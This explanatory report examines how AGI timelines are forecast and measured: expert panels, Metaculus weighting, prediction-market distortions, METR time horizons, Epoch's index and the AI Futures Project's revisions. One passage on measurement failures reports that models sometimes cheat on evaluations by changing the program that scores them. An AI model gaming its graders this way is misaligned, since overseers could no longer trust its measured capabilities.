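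The AGI question also depends on the panel's own verdict, and a question with a similar design had already drawn criticism in the first wave. Panellists estimated what share of their fellow members would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" to describe AI progress in 2030, and the report presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal objected that these are different quantities. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the others to call it rapid, should answer 23% despite seeing no chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after the criticism, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

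The AGI question is less exposed to this problem because people forecast when the panel will cross a 50% threshold. But the answer still depends on who will be on the panel. A panellist who expects cautious economists to outnumber AI researchers in 2040 has a reason to give a later date, whatever the technology can do by then.

### Comparison with the 2022 tournament

The panel's precursor was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran over four months in 2022. Its 169 participants went through four stages of discussion and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) later reported 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

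The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, with a range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. Comparing these with the 2026 dates suggests that the superforecasters moved 13 years earlier and the experts four years later, so that the superforecasters went from being more sceptical than the experts to slightly less sceptical.

That comparison is too weak to show a trend. The two projects defined the event differently and recruited different experts, and only a few tournament participants answered the date question. The 2026 dates are also conditional on agreement coming before 2100, which rules out the late answers that stretched the superforecasters' range to 2120.

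The panel's question is closer in form to a tournament question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists, since both depend on human judgment. But Bostrom could reach that verdict years before or after a majority of several hundred experts and forecasters.

The impact question is better evidence that superforecasters have changed their views more than experts have, because the same people answered it twice. The superforecasters' average rose almost twice as much as the experts', though it remained lower in 2026.

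### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus publishes a "Community Prediction" for each question, which is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers these from 1, the oldest, to N, the newest. The weight of forecast n is proportional to:

w(n) = e^√n

The weights rise steeply toward the newest forecasts. On a question with 1,800 standing forecasts, roughly the number on the AGI questions, the newest 57 carry half of the total weight and the oldest 900 together carry about three millionths. Metaculus intended something like this, so that the combined forecast on a question with many forecasters can change with news before hundreds of them update their forecasts.

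The drawback is that a few new arrivals can move the forecast a long way. Suppose 1,800 people all give an event a 30% chance, and then 60 newcomers all give it 70%. The newcomers make up 3% of the forecasters but hold about 51% of the weight, so the community forecast jumps to 70%. An unweighted median would stay at 30%. Real newcomers disagree with one another, which makes the jumps smaller, but people who visit an AGI question in the week after an impressive model release may well be those who were impressed by it.

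Departures have the same effect. Metaculus gives the example of three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20%, whose median is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the community forecast falls to 50%.

Old forecasts are a problem for any question that stays open for years. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster confirms or changes it. This works well for a question that lasts a year, because forecasts expire after about five weeks. The question about weakly general AI opened in January 2020 and closes in January 2200, so its forecasts expire after 18 years, and one made on the opening day would stand until 2038.

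On the AGI questions, old forecasts lose influence only because newer ones outrank them. Forecasters who still hold their old view can restore its weight by pressing a button. Metaculus's *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* encourages them to do so, saying it should make the community forecast more accurate. Two people with the same opinion can therefore have very different influence, depending on how often they visit the site.

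Changes to a question can also move the forecast date. The weakly general AI question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and had the same four kinds of test. After Metaculus changed "Artificial General Intelligence" to "weakly general AI", anyone who read only the title had a reason to give an earlier date.

Metaculus's administrators can also clarify the rules of an open question. They prefer to do this soon after it opens, and they try to avoid changing its meaning because that is unfair to people who have already forecast. If an outside source or organisation disappears, they look for an equivalent. The Loebner Prize is gone, so forecasters have to guess which version of the Turing test Metaculus would accept, and an announcement of which one it accepts could by itself shift the forecast date.

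### The two AGI series

Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI has moved in both directions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the forecast was for January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the one made in early 2020, which implies that the 2020 forecast was for around 2051. When a user of the prediction site Manifold opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, Metaculus's forecast was for an even earlier date, 18 October 2025. By February 2025 it had moved later, to October 2027.

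| When Metaculus showed the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The March 2026 figure comes from a stored copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Sarma and colleagues describe a forecast that fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They are probably referring to the forecast for the first general AI system.

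Between August 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. The passage of time can explain the whole shift, without forecasters having become more sceptical. On 31 August 2025, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, a median of 19 April 2027 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. The question was still open after January, so the probability on those early dates had to move to later ones. Removing the part of the August curve that had passed by late July 2026 puts the median of the remainder around the middle of 2029, almost a year later than the date Metaculus showed in July 2026, 23 August 2028. This rough calculation, from three points on the curve, suggests that forecasters had become more optimistic about early arrival, if anything.

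The forecast date for the first general AI system has been steadier, staying between July 2032 and June 2033 in all these readings. In October 2025, the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045, so a shift of a few months is small compared with forecasters' uncertainty.

From October 2025 to July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved ten months later, while the date for the first general AI system moved eight months earlier. Greater confidence in AI should bring both forward. They may have diverged because the easier question, on weakly general AI, now depends heavily on whether anyone will bother to run its tests. Companies have little reason to enter a model in an old-style Turing test or have it learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the rules require a single system to pass all the tests. One trader on the Manifold market cited the video game and the single-system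 rule as reasons for betting against weak AGI.

Metaculus offers little help in choosing between explanations. Users can vote on the "key factors" behind a forecast, but in October 2025 the factors on its question page included an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, which had 22 votes. The institute's panel helps much more because its members explain their forecasts in writing. Experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words in the first three waves.

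Metaculus also tracks the step from AGI to superintelligence. Its median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI fell from 42.2 months in February 2025 to 32.8 months in October. Only 332 people had forecast on this question by October, so about 24 of them could have held half the weight in the median. The nine-month fall could therefore reflect the forecasts of a few people.

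### What prediction markets add

In a prediction market, people trade shares whose value depends on whether an event happens. In a market on AGI by the end of 2050, a "yes" share might pay $1 if AGI arrives by then, and a "no" share $1 if it doesn't. A "yes" price of 40 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 40%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can buy "yes" shares, which pushes the price up. Kalshi, an American exchange, uses real money, while Manifold mostly uses play money.

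Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that Metaculus is not a market of this kind. Each forecaster submits a probability, and nobody can gain influence by staking more. In a market, someone with strong evidence can move the price alone by betting heavily, which can bring new information into the price within minutes if enough people are trading.

Prediction markets on long-range AGI questions often have few traders. Manifold's version of *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses the same rules as the Metaculus question and closes in 2100, had 23. Its expected date was 2036.04, or mid-January 2036, in both April and December 2025, and 2036.38 in April 2026. The date probably didn't move between April and December 2025 because almost nobody was trading, though the traders may have seen no reason to change their minds. Another Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong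 AGI question too weak?*, which closes in the year 3000, put the chance at 76% with seven traders.

Distant payouts keep people away and also distort the price. Suppose that in late 2026 a trader gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2050. A "no" share would then pay 50 cents on average, but not for 24 years. If the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, that is worth about 20 cents today:

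0.50 / 1.04^24 ≈ 0.195

This trader wouldn't pay more than 20 cents for "no", even though the probability is 50%. The "yes" price could therefore climb to about 80 cents before the trader had any reason to bet against it. The delay affects "yes" shares less, because a market can pay them as soon as AGI arrives. As a result, the price tends to be too high and the date it implies too early. An exchange that paid interest on stakes could remove most of this distortion.

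Another distortion works in the opposite direction. People who expect AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, have little use for winnings paid when it arrives, so they may not buy "yes" shares even when they think the price is too low. Traders can also sell before the event is settled, so some will buy because they expect excitement about AI to raise the price next month, whatever they believe about 2050.

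Short-dated markets avoid most of these problems. In March 2025, the Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of that year had 268 traders and a price of 29%. Metaculus's February curve gave about 25% for the same deadline, so two crowds with different incentives gave similar estimates. The agreement is only suggestive, because the market's rules required industry experts to agree that weak AGI had arrived, and one trader did not accept experts as neutral judges.

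A tracker could learn more from a series of such markets, all with the same written rules, on whether AGI will arrive by the end of the following year. Each market would pay out within about a year, so traders would lose little by tying up their money. The prices would cover only the near term, but that is where a sudden change of opinion leaves governments the least time to respond.

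## Reading capability measurements and technical reviews

Capability measurements can show progress before surveys, panels and markets reflect it. But the AGI date an analyst gets from them can vary by years, depending on which trend line and end point the analyst chooses.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for 16 hours.

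METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, explains the method. METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. For most of them, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

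p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this step as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which is equivalent.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its tracker in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. If 16 hours were exact, the curve through those two points would have b = 1 and would give these values:

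| Chance of success | Task length for a person |
|---|---|
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 9% | 167 hours, about a working month |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result, so the top rows of the table are only illustrations. They do support the cognitive scientist Marcus's objection, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that 50% is an arbitrary threshold and a low bar for reliability. METR replies in part that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, which would mean that the choice of threshold affects the length of the horizons much more than their growth rate.

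A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and the rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How Epoch's index combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time. Early models score close to zero, later ones score close to 100%, and the next benchmark has a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves nothing to draw a long-term trend line on. METR's solution is to express every task in human time. Epoch AI instead estimates a capability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best explain all the results together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)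 uses a curve of this form:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If one model has been tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 connect benchmarks 1 and 3.

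Epoch gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, a score of 167. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 160, and a is 0.1 for both. The expected scores are:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (150) | 88% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra (167) | 98% | 67% |

The same 17-point improvement adds 10 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 40 on the other, so someone following only the easy one would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

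The index covers more kinds of ability than METR's tasks, but its points don't correspond to any amount of work, so a score of 167 is only meaningful in comparison with other models' scores, while a horizon of 16 hours has some meaning by itself.

### The trends in late 2026

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) gives doubling times for the old and new sets, and these times depend heavily on where the trend line starts.

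| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The full series barely changed, partly because METR couldn't retest the oldest models and kept their old values. The confidence interval on the new tasks since 2023 is 107 to 161 days.

Several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes that figure to METR's original chart, which gave seven months. Epoch's index roughly supports the four-month estimate. It rose about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, and Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. That implies about 2.8 doublings a year, or one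 every 4.3 months.

METR published a new update in November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful.

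Companies have also begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of these two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling about every year and a half. Agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which made the curve flatter.

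The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curve far below two hours. But Naam also reports slow growth at 80% in OpenAI's data and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and tool errors, estimates the latest horizon at 16 minutes. He puts Google's equivalent at nine minutes. So METR's finding that the two thresholds grow at similar rates may not apply to everyday research. Alternatively, researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would make progress look slower than it was.

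### From a trend to a date

To turn a trend into a date, an analyst chooses a target horizon and counts the doublings needed to reach it:

Doublings = log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings, which is 10 months at 89 days per doubling and 22 months at 196 days. Counting from spring 2026, month-long tasks would arrive in early 2027 at the faster rate and in early 2028 at the slower one. The table gives the waits for other targets.

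| Target | Doublings | Months at 89 days | Months at 4 months | Months at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 | 13.5 | 22 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 | 28 | 45 |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 30 | 41 | 66 |

Starting instead from Claude Mythos Preview's 4-hour horizon at an 80% success rate adds two doublings to every row, or eight months if the horizon doubles every four months.

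The choice of tasks makes a larger difference. If the horizon starts at the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October figures and doubles every five months, it would reach month-long tasks around May 2029. With METR's tasks and a four-month doubling time, the date is about two years earlier.

The data don't identify the time horizon that would amount to AGI. One could argue for a month, because many projects take about that long, or for several years, because people build up knowledge of a job over that time. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks suit someone with no background on the project, such as a new freelancer, whereas most employees rely on what they know about their colleagues and earlier work. Most jobs also involve other people and results that a computer can't score.

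METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AGI requires competence in an area where the horizon is a hundred times shorter than in software, it needs 6.6 more doublings, or more than two years at the four-month rate. This assumes the weaker area improves as fast as software. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but work that a computer can't score may not follow them.

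Critics disagree about how much the measurements show after these allowances. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that they show almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He points out that the tasks rarely involve limited resources, other agents or serious penalties for mistakes, and that few people supplied the human completion times. Those are good reasons to distrust a date taken straight from the chart. But OpenAI's agents also improved on real research tasks, starting from a much lower level, so the progress isn't confined to METR's tests. Second Thoughts takes a middle position, arguing that METR's original study provided little evidence about AGI except against the most aggressive forecasts.

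Researchers who publish timeline models add explicit assumptions about these gaps instead of reading a date off the line.

### Equal steps may not be equally hard

Extrapolation assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is about as hard as the last. The statistician Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 26 AI systems and METR's 228 tasks to estimate from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

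This affects the choice of starting year. METR puts the horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Models crossed the easy range in those two years, so trend lines that start in 2023 or 2024 include a period when horizons could grow quickly without an equally large gain in ability. This is a reason for caution about the 89-day figure, but it doesn't show that growth has since slowed.

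If METR's human times are too long because its contractors take twice as long as true experts, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is unchanged. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time always moved by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at the four-month rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

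### How the measurements fail

Saturation is the most familiar problem. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. When FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model solved around 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. That score leaves one of the 43 problems unsolved, so even a far better model could solve only one more.

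METR's tasks have the same problem at the long end. As Lee explains, METR needs tasks that a model can't do to find the upper limit of its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which left few tasks for estimating the length at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the four-month rate. METR now warns that all measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

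Marcus argues that the 80% horizon still has plenty of room to rise. At 4 hours, it is well within the range METR can test, which makes it the more useful figure for tracking.

Long tasks are slow to add because someone has to do them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those, and the other 26 have estimated times.

Faulty tasks matter more as models improve. Suppose errors in the instructions or scoring make 10% of tasks of every length impossible. A model with true horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%, as in the earlier example, would have measured horizons of 12.8 hours and 2 hours, reductions of a fifth and a half. The 80% horizon therefore avoids one problem but is more sensitive to faulty tasks. Such errors can be common. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

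Models can also cheat, for example by changing the program that scores them. METR searches for suspicious attempts and several people review them, but the reviewers still have to decide how to count cheating. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in four of ten attempts, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR drops the cheating attempts and 70% if it accepts them. Each rate would produce a different horizon. METR did not consider its June 2026 horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust, and a tracker should record the rule for cheating alongside any such figure.

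### Keeping a series comparable

Repairing a benchmark changes what it measures. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 for Time Horizon 1.1. Estimates for older models then mostly fell, while those for newer models rose.

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
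| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5 came out 21 months after this version of GPT-4. Its horizon was 16 times as long on the old tasks, which implies a doubling every 5.2 months. For the same two models, the new tasks give a ratio of 59, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, but a chart that switched from the old estimates to the new ones partway through would still show a misleading trend.

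No single conversion factor can join the two sets, because the changes range from −57% to +55%. It is better to test old and new models on the new tasks and recalculate the whole series. METR did this for 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools. Keeping old models available for testing would make future recalculations easier.

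METR also tested how changing its testing software affected the results. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. These differences are within the wide margins of error, but they show why a dataset needs a version number for the software as well as the tasks. METR publishes the data for both versions, but its tracker's explanatory notes still list GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is close to the old estimate. The new estimate is more than an hour longer.

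Benchmarks are easier to replace in Epoch's index, because new ones can be added and linked to old ones through models tested on both. But every new result can slightly change past scores. Epoch's tables have listed o1 at both 142.3 and 142.7, so a tracker should download the whole series each time instead of adding the latest score to an old copy.

Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping test questions secret and refreshing benchmarks as often as monthly, which makes it harder for models to learn the answers in training. To keep scores comparable over a long series, each new set should include some old questions, or some old models should be retested on it. Otherwise scores could rise only because the new questions were easier.

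### What periodic reviews add

A fitted line can't show why progress happened or whether its causes will last, but technical reviews can address both questions. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes a review every five years. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in 2025, with a second edition in February 2026.

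| Review | Statement about progress |
|---|---|
| AI100, 2016 | Machines with lasting goals of their own are unlikely in the near future |
| AI100, 2021 | Almost all the main areas of AI have made major progress in five years |
| AI100, 2026 | The pace has been unprecedented, and the next five years could be as surprising if it continues |
| Safety Report, January 2025 | Experts variously expect slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress |
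| Safety Report, October 2025 update | Capabilities are still improving, mainly through better reasoning methods |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | Progress by 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate |

The AI100 statements sound increasingly confident about rapid progress, but the first isn't directly comparable with the others. The 2016 panel's task was to describe how AI might affect life in a typical North American city by 2030. The 2021 panel answered a list of standing questions that each panel receives. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports that the 2026 panel answered 12 of these questions and compared developments with the 2021 panel's assessments.

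Reviews are easier to compare over time when each panel answers the same standing questions, just as surveys are when their wording stays fixed. When panels choose their own topics, a new chapter on some danger may reflect new evidence or just a new author's interests. A panel with a standing question has to address the subject even when little has changed, and readers can compare its answer directly with the previous one. Differences in membership can still affect the answers, and words such as "major" and "unprecedented" have no fixed scale.

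The 2026 panel also concluded that recent advances came from training on ever more data with ever more computing power, and that this approach is running into limits on both. It sees the frontier shifting towards reasoning and towards using more computing power when a model answers. The *International AI Safety Report* had described a similar shift in October 2025. For someone extrapolating METR's trend, this matters more than another data point, because growth that depends on a new method could slow once developers have used up the easy gains. Growth could also continue if they find another method, and neither review establishes which is more likely.

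Five years is a long time between editions, because at METR's long-run rate, time horizons grow more than 600-fold in that period. The *International AI Safety Report* has interim updates, but each covers only part of the subject. Its October 2025 update covered capabilities and the risks they create, and its November update covered safeguards. Readers therefore can't assume that nothing has changed on a topic just because an update doesn't mention it.

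The report's statements about the future are also too broad to track. In both January 2025 and February 2026, they allowed for anything from slow to very fast progress. Experts could have become much more confident in one of those outcomes without any change in the wording. Every panel member could instead estimate the probability that, within five years, AI will complete month-long software projects at least 80% of the time. Each later panel could answer the same question, publish the spread of its answers and check the earlier forecasts against what happened.

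## Revising a timeline model in public

When a survey's date moves, readers usually have to guess why. Forecasters who publish a model have to write down their assumptions, so readers can look for the ones that changed. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has publicly revised its dates several times since April 2025, moving them later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

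A revision can come from new evidence about AI, a change to the model, a change to the threshold a system has to reach, or some combination of these. Only new evidence is a reason to think the technology is moving faster or slower than expected.

### How the model produces a date

The group released its current model in December 2025. In the model, AI first automates coding, then research taste (the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running), and then improves itself at increasing speed. The central quantity is effective compute:

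Effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

A company doubles its effective compute if it trains with twice the computing power, or if it finds methods that need half as much for the same result. Greater effective compute makes AI better at research, so it finds efficient methods sooner, which raises effective compute again.

To predict when an automated coder will arrive, the forecasters need to estimate how much effective compute it requires. According to the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, the original model based this estimate on METR's time horizons. A forecaster chose the horizon an automated coder would need and worked out the corresponding effective compute. In August the group also used coding uplift (how much faster people program with AI) and AI companies' revenue, which reflects how useful customers find the products. Assumptions about research automation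 determine how soon the later milestones follow.

Nobody knows these values exactly, so each forecaster gives a range for every one. A computer draws a value from each range, runs the model forward and records when each milestone arrives. Many runs produce a distribution of dates. Because forecasters choose their own ranges, the same model can give them different dates. They also publish overall forecasts, which adjust for what they think the model leaves out.

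### The revisions up to August 2026

| Published | Forecast | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 (Kokotajlo) | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Automated coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | Changed model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | New evidence, and a lower threshold for Kokotajlo |
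| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: around the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) | Changed model, with little change in dates |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 (all authors) | New evidence |

The series begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. The group kept 2027, which was never its median, because he still considered it the most likely single year. The other authors' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Astral Codex Ten suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

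The December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of this shift to one assumption, that AI would speed up AI research less before it could fully automate coding. The later forecast therefore came largely from a changed judgement about how research works, which METR's findings would challenge ten months later.

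Press reports that winter gave 2034 as the group's new date. That year fits superintelligence, the last milestone in the model, but not the automated coder, for which Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Part of the seven-year gap between 2034 and the 2027 in the scenario's title comes from comparing a new central estimate with one author's most likely year.

By April 2026 both forecasters had moved back towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites as evidence the continued rapid growth in METR's time horizons and the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The group also estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would put the arrival of the automated coder in 2028. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline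 Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports the shift as eighteen months in a single quarterly update.

Some of Kokotajlo's shift had nothing to do with that evidence. He also cut the time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The number of doublings this saves is:

log₂(3 / 1) ≈ 1.6

If horizons double every four months, the lower threshold could account for a little over six months of the roughly year-and-a-half change in his median, or more than a third. The share would be smaller if doublings speed up over time, and larger if they take longer than four months.

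A one-year horizon is no easier to defend than a three-year one. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that an engineer does at most about ten years of pure software work in a career, so 80% reliability on ten-year tasks would be superhuman. The same commenter thought that an AI able to do a month's work in 20 minutes, with the same reliability, was already superhuman. Those two thresholds are almost seven doublings apart, which is more than two years if the horizon doubles every four months.

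Critics also questioned the 65% figure. Second Thoughts pointed out that it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The measure closest to the model's central mechanism, how much AI was speeding up research, was the furthest behind at that point. By the group's own estimate, it was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Revenue was 80% of the prediction and, according to a reply to the article, had since overtaken it.

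In its August update, the group rebuilt part of its model and judged its evidence to be much better, but its dates became only slightly earlier. This was the opposite of the pattern in April. Someone who followed only the medians would have missed the change in the basis for them.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and conducted about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

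METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

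METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had mattered in late 2025. AI helped mostly as an assistant to researchers, and could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of a whole company takes much more than doubling the speed of its researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Effective compute is the product of training compute and software efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If training compute supplies a third of the growth and keeps its old pace, doubling the total requires software's contribution to rise from two thirds to five thirds of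 the original rate, which means software has to improve 2.5 times as fast. If training compute supplies half, software has to improve three times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't provide more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

Software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The result is sensitive to the assumption that labour and compute are equally important, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take about 4 times as much labour if the exponent were 0.7, and about 21 times as much if it were 0.3.

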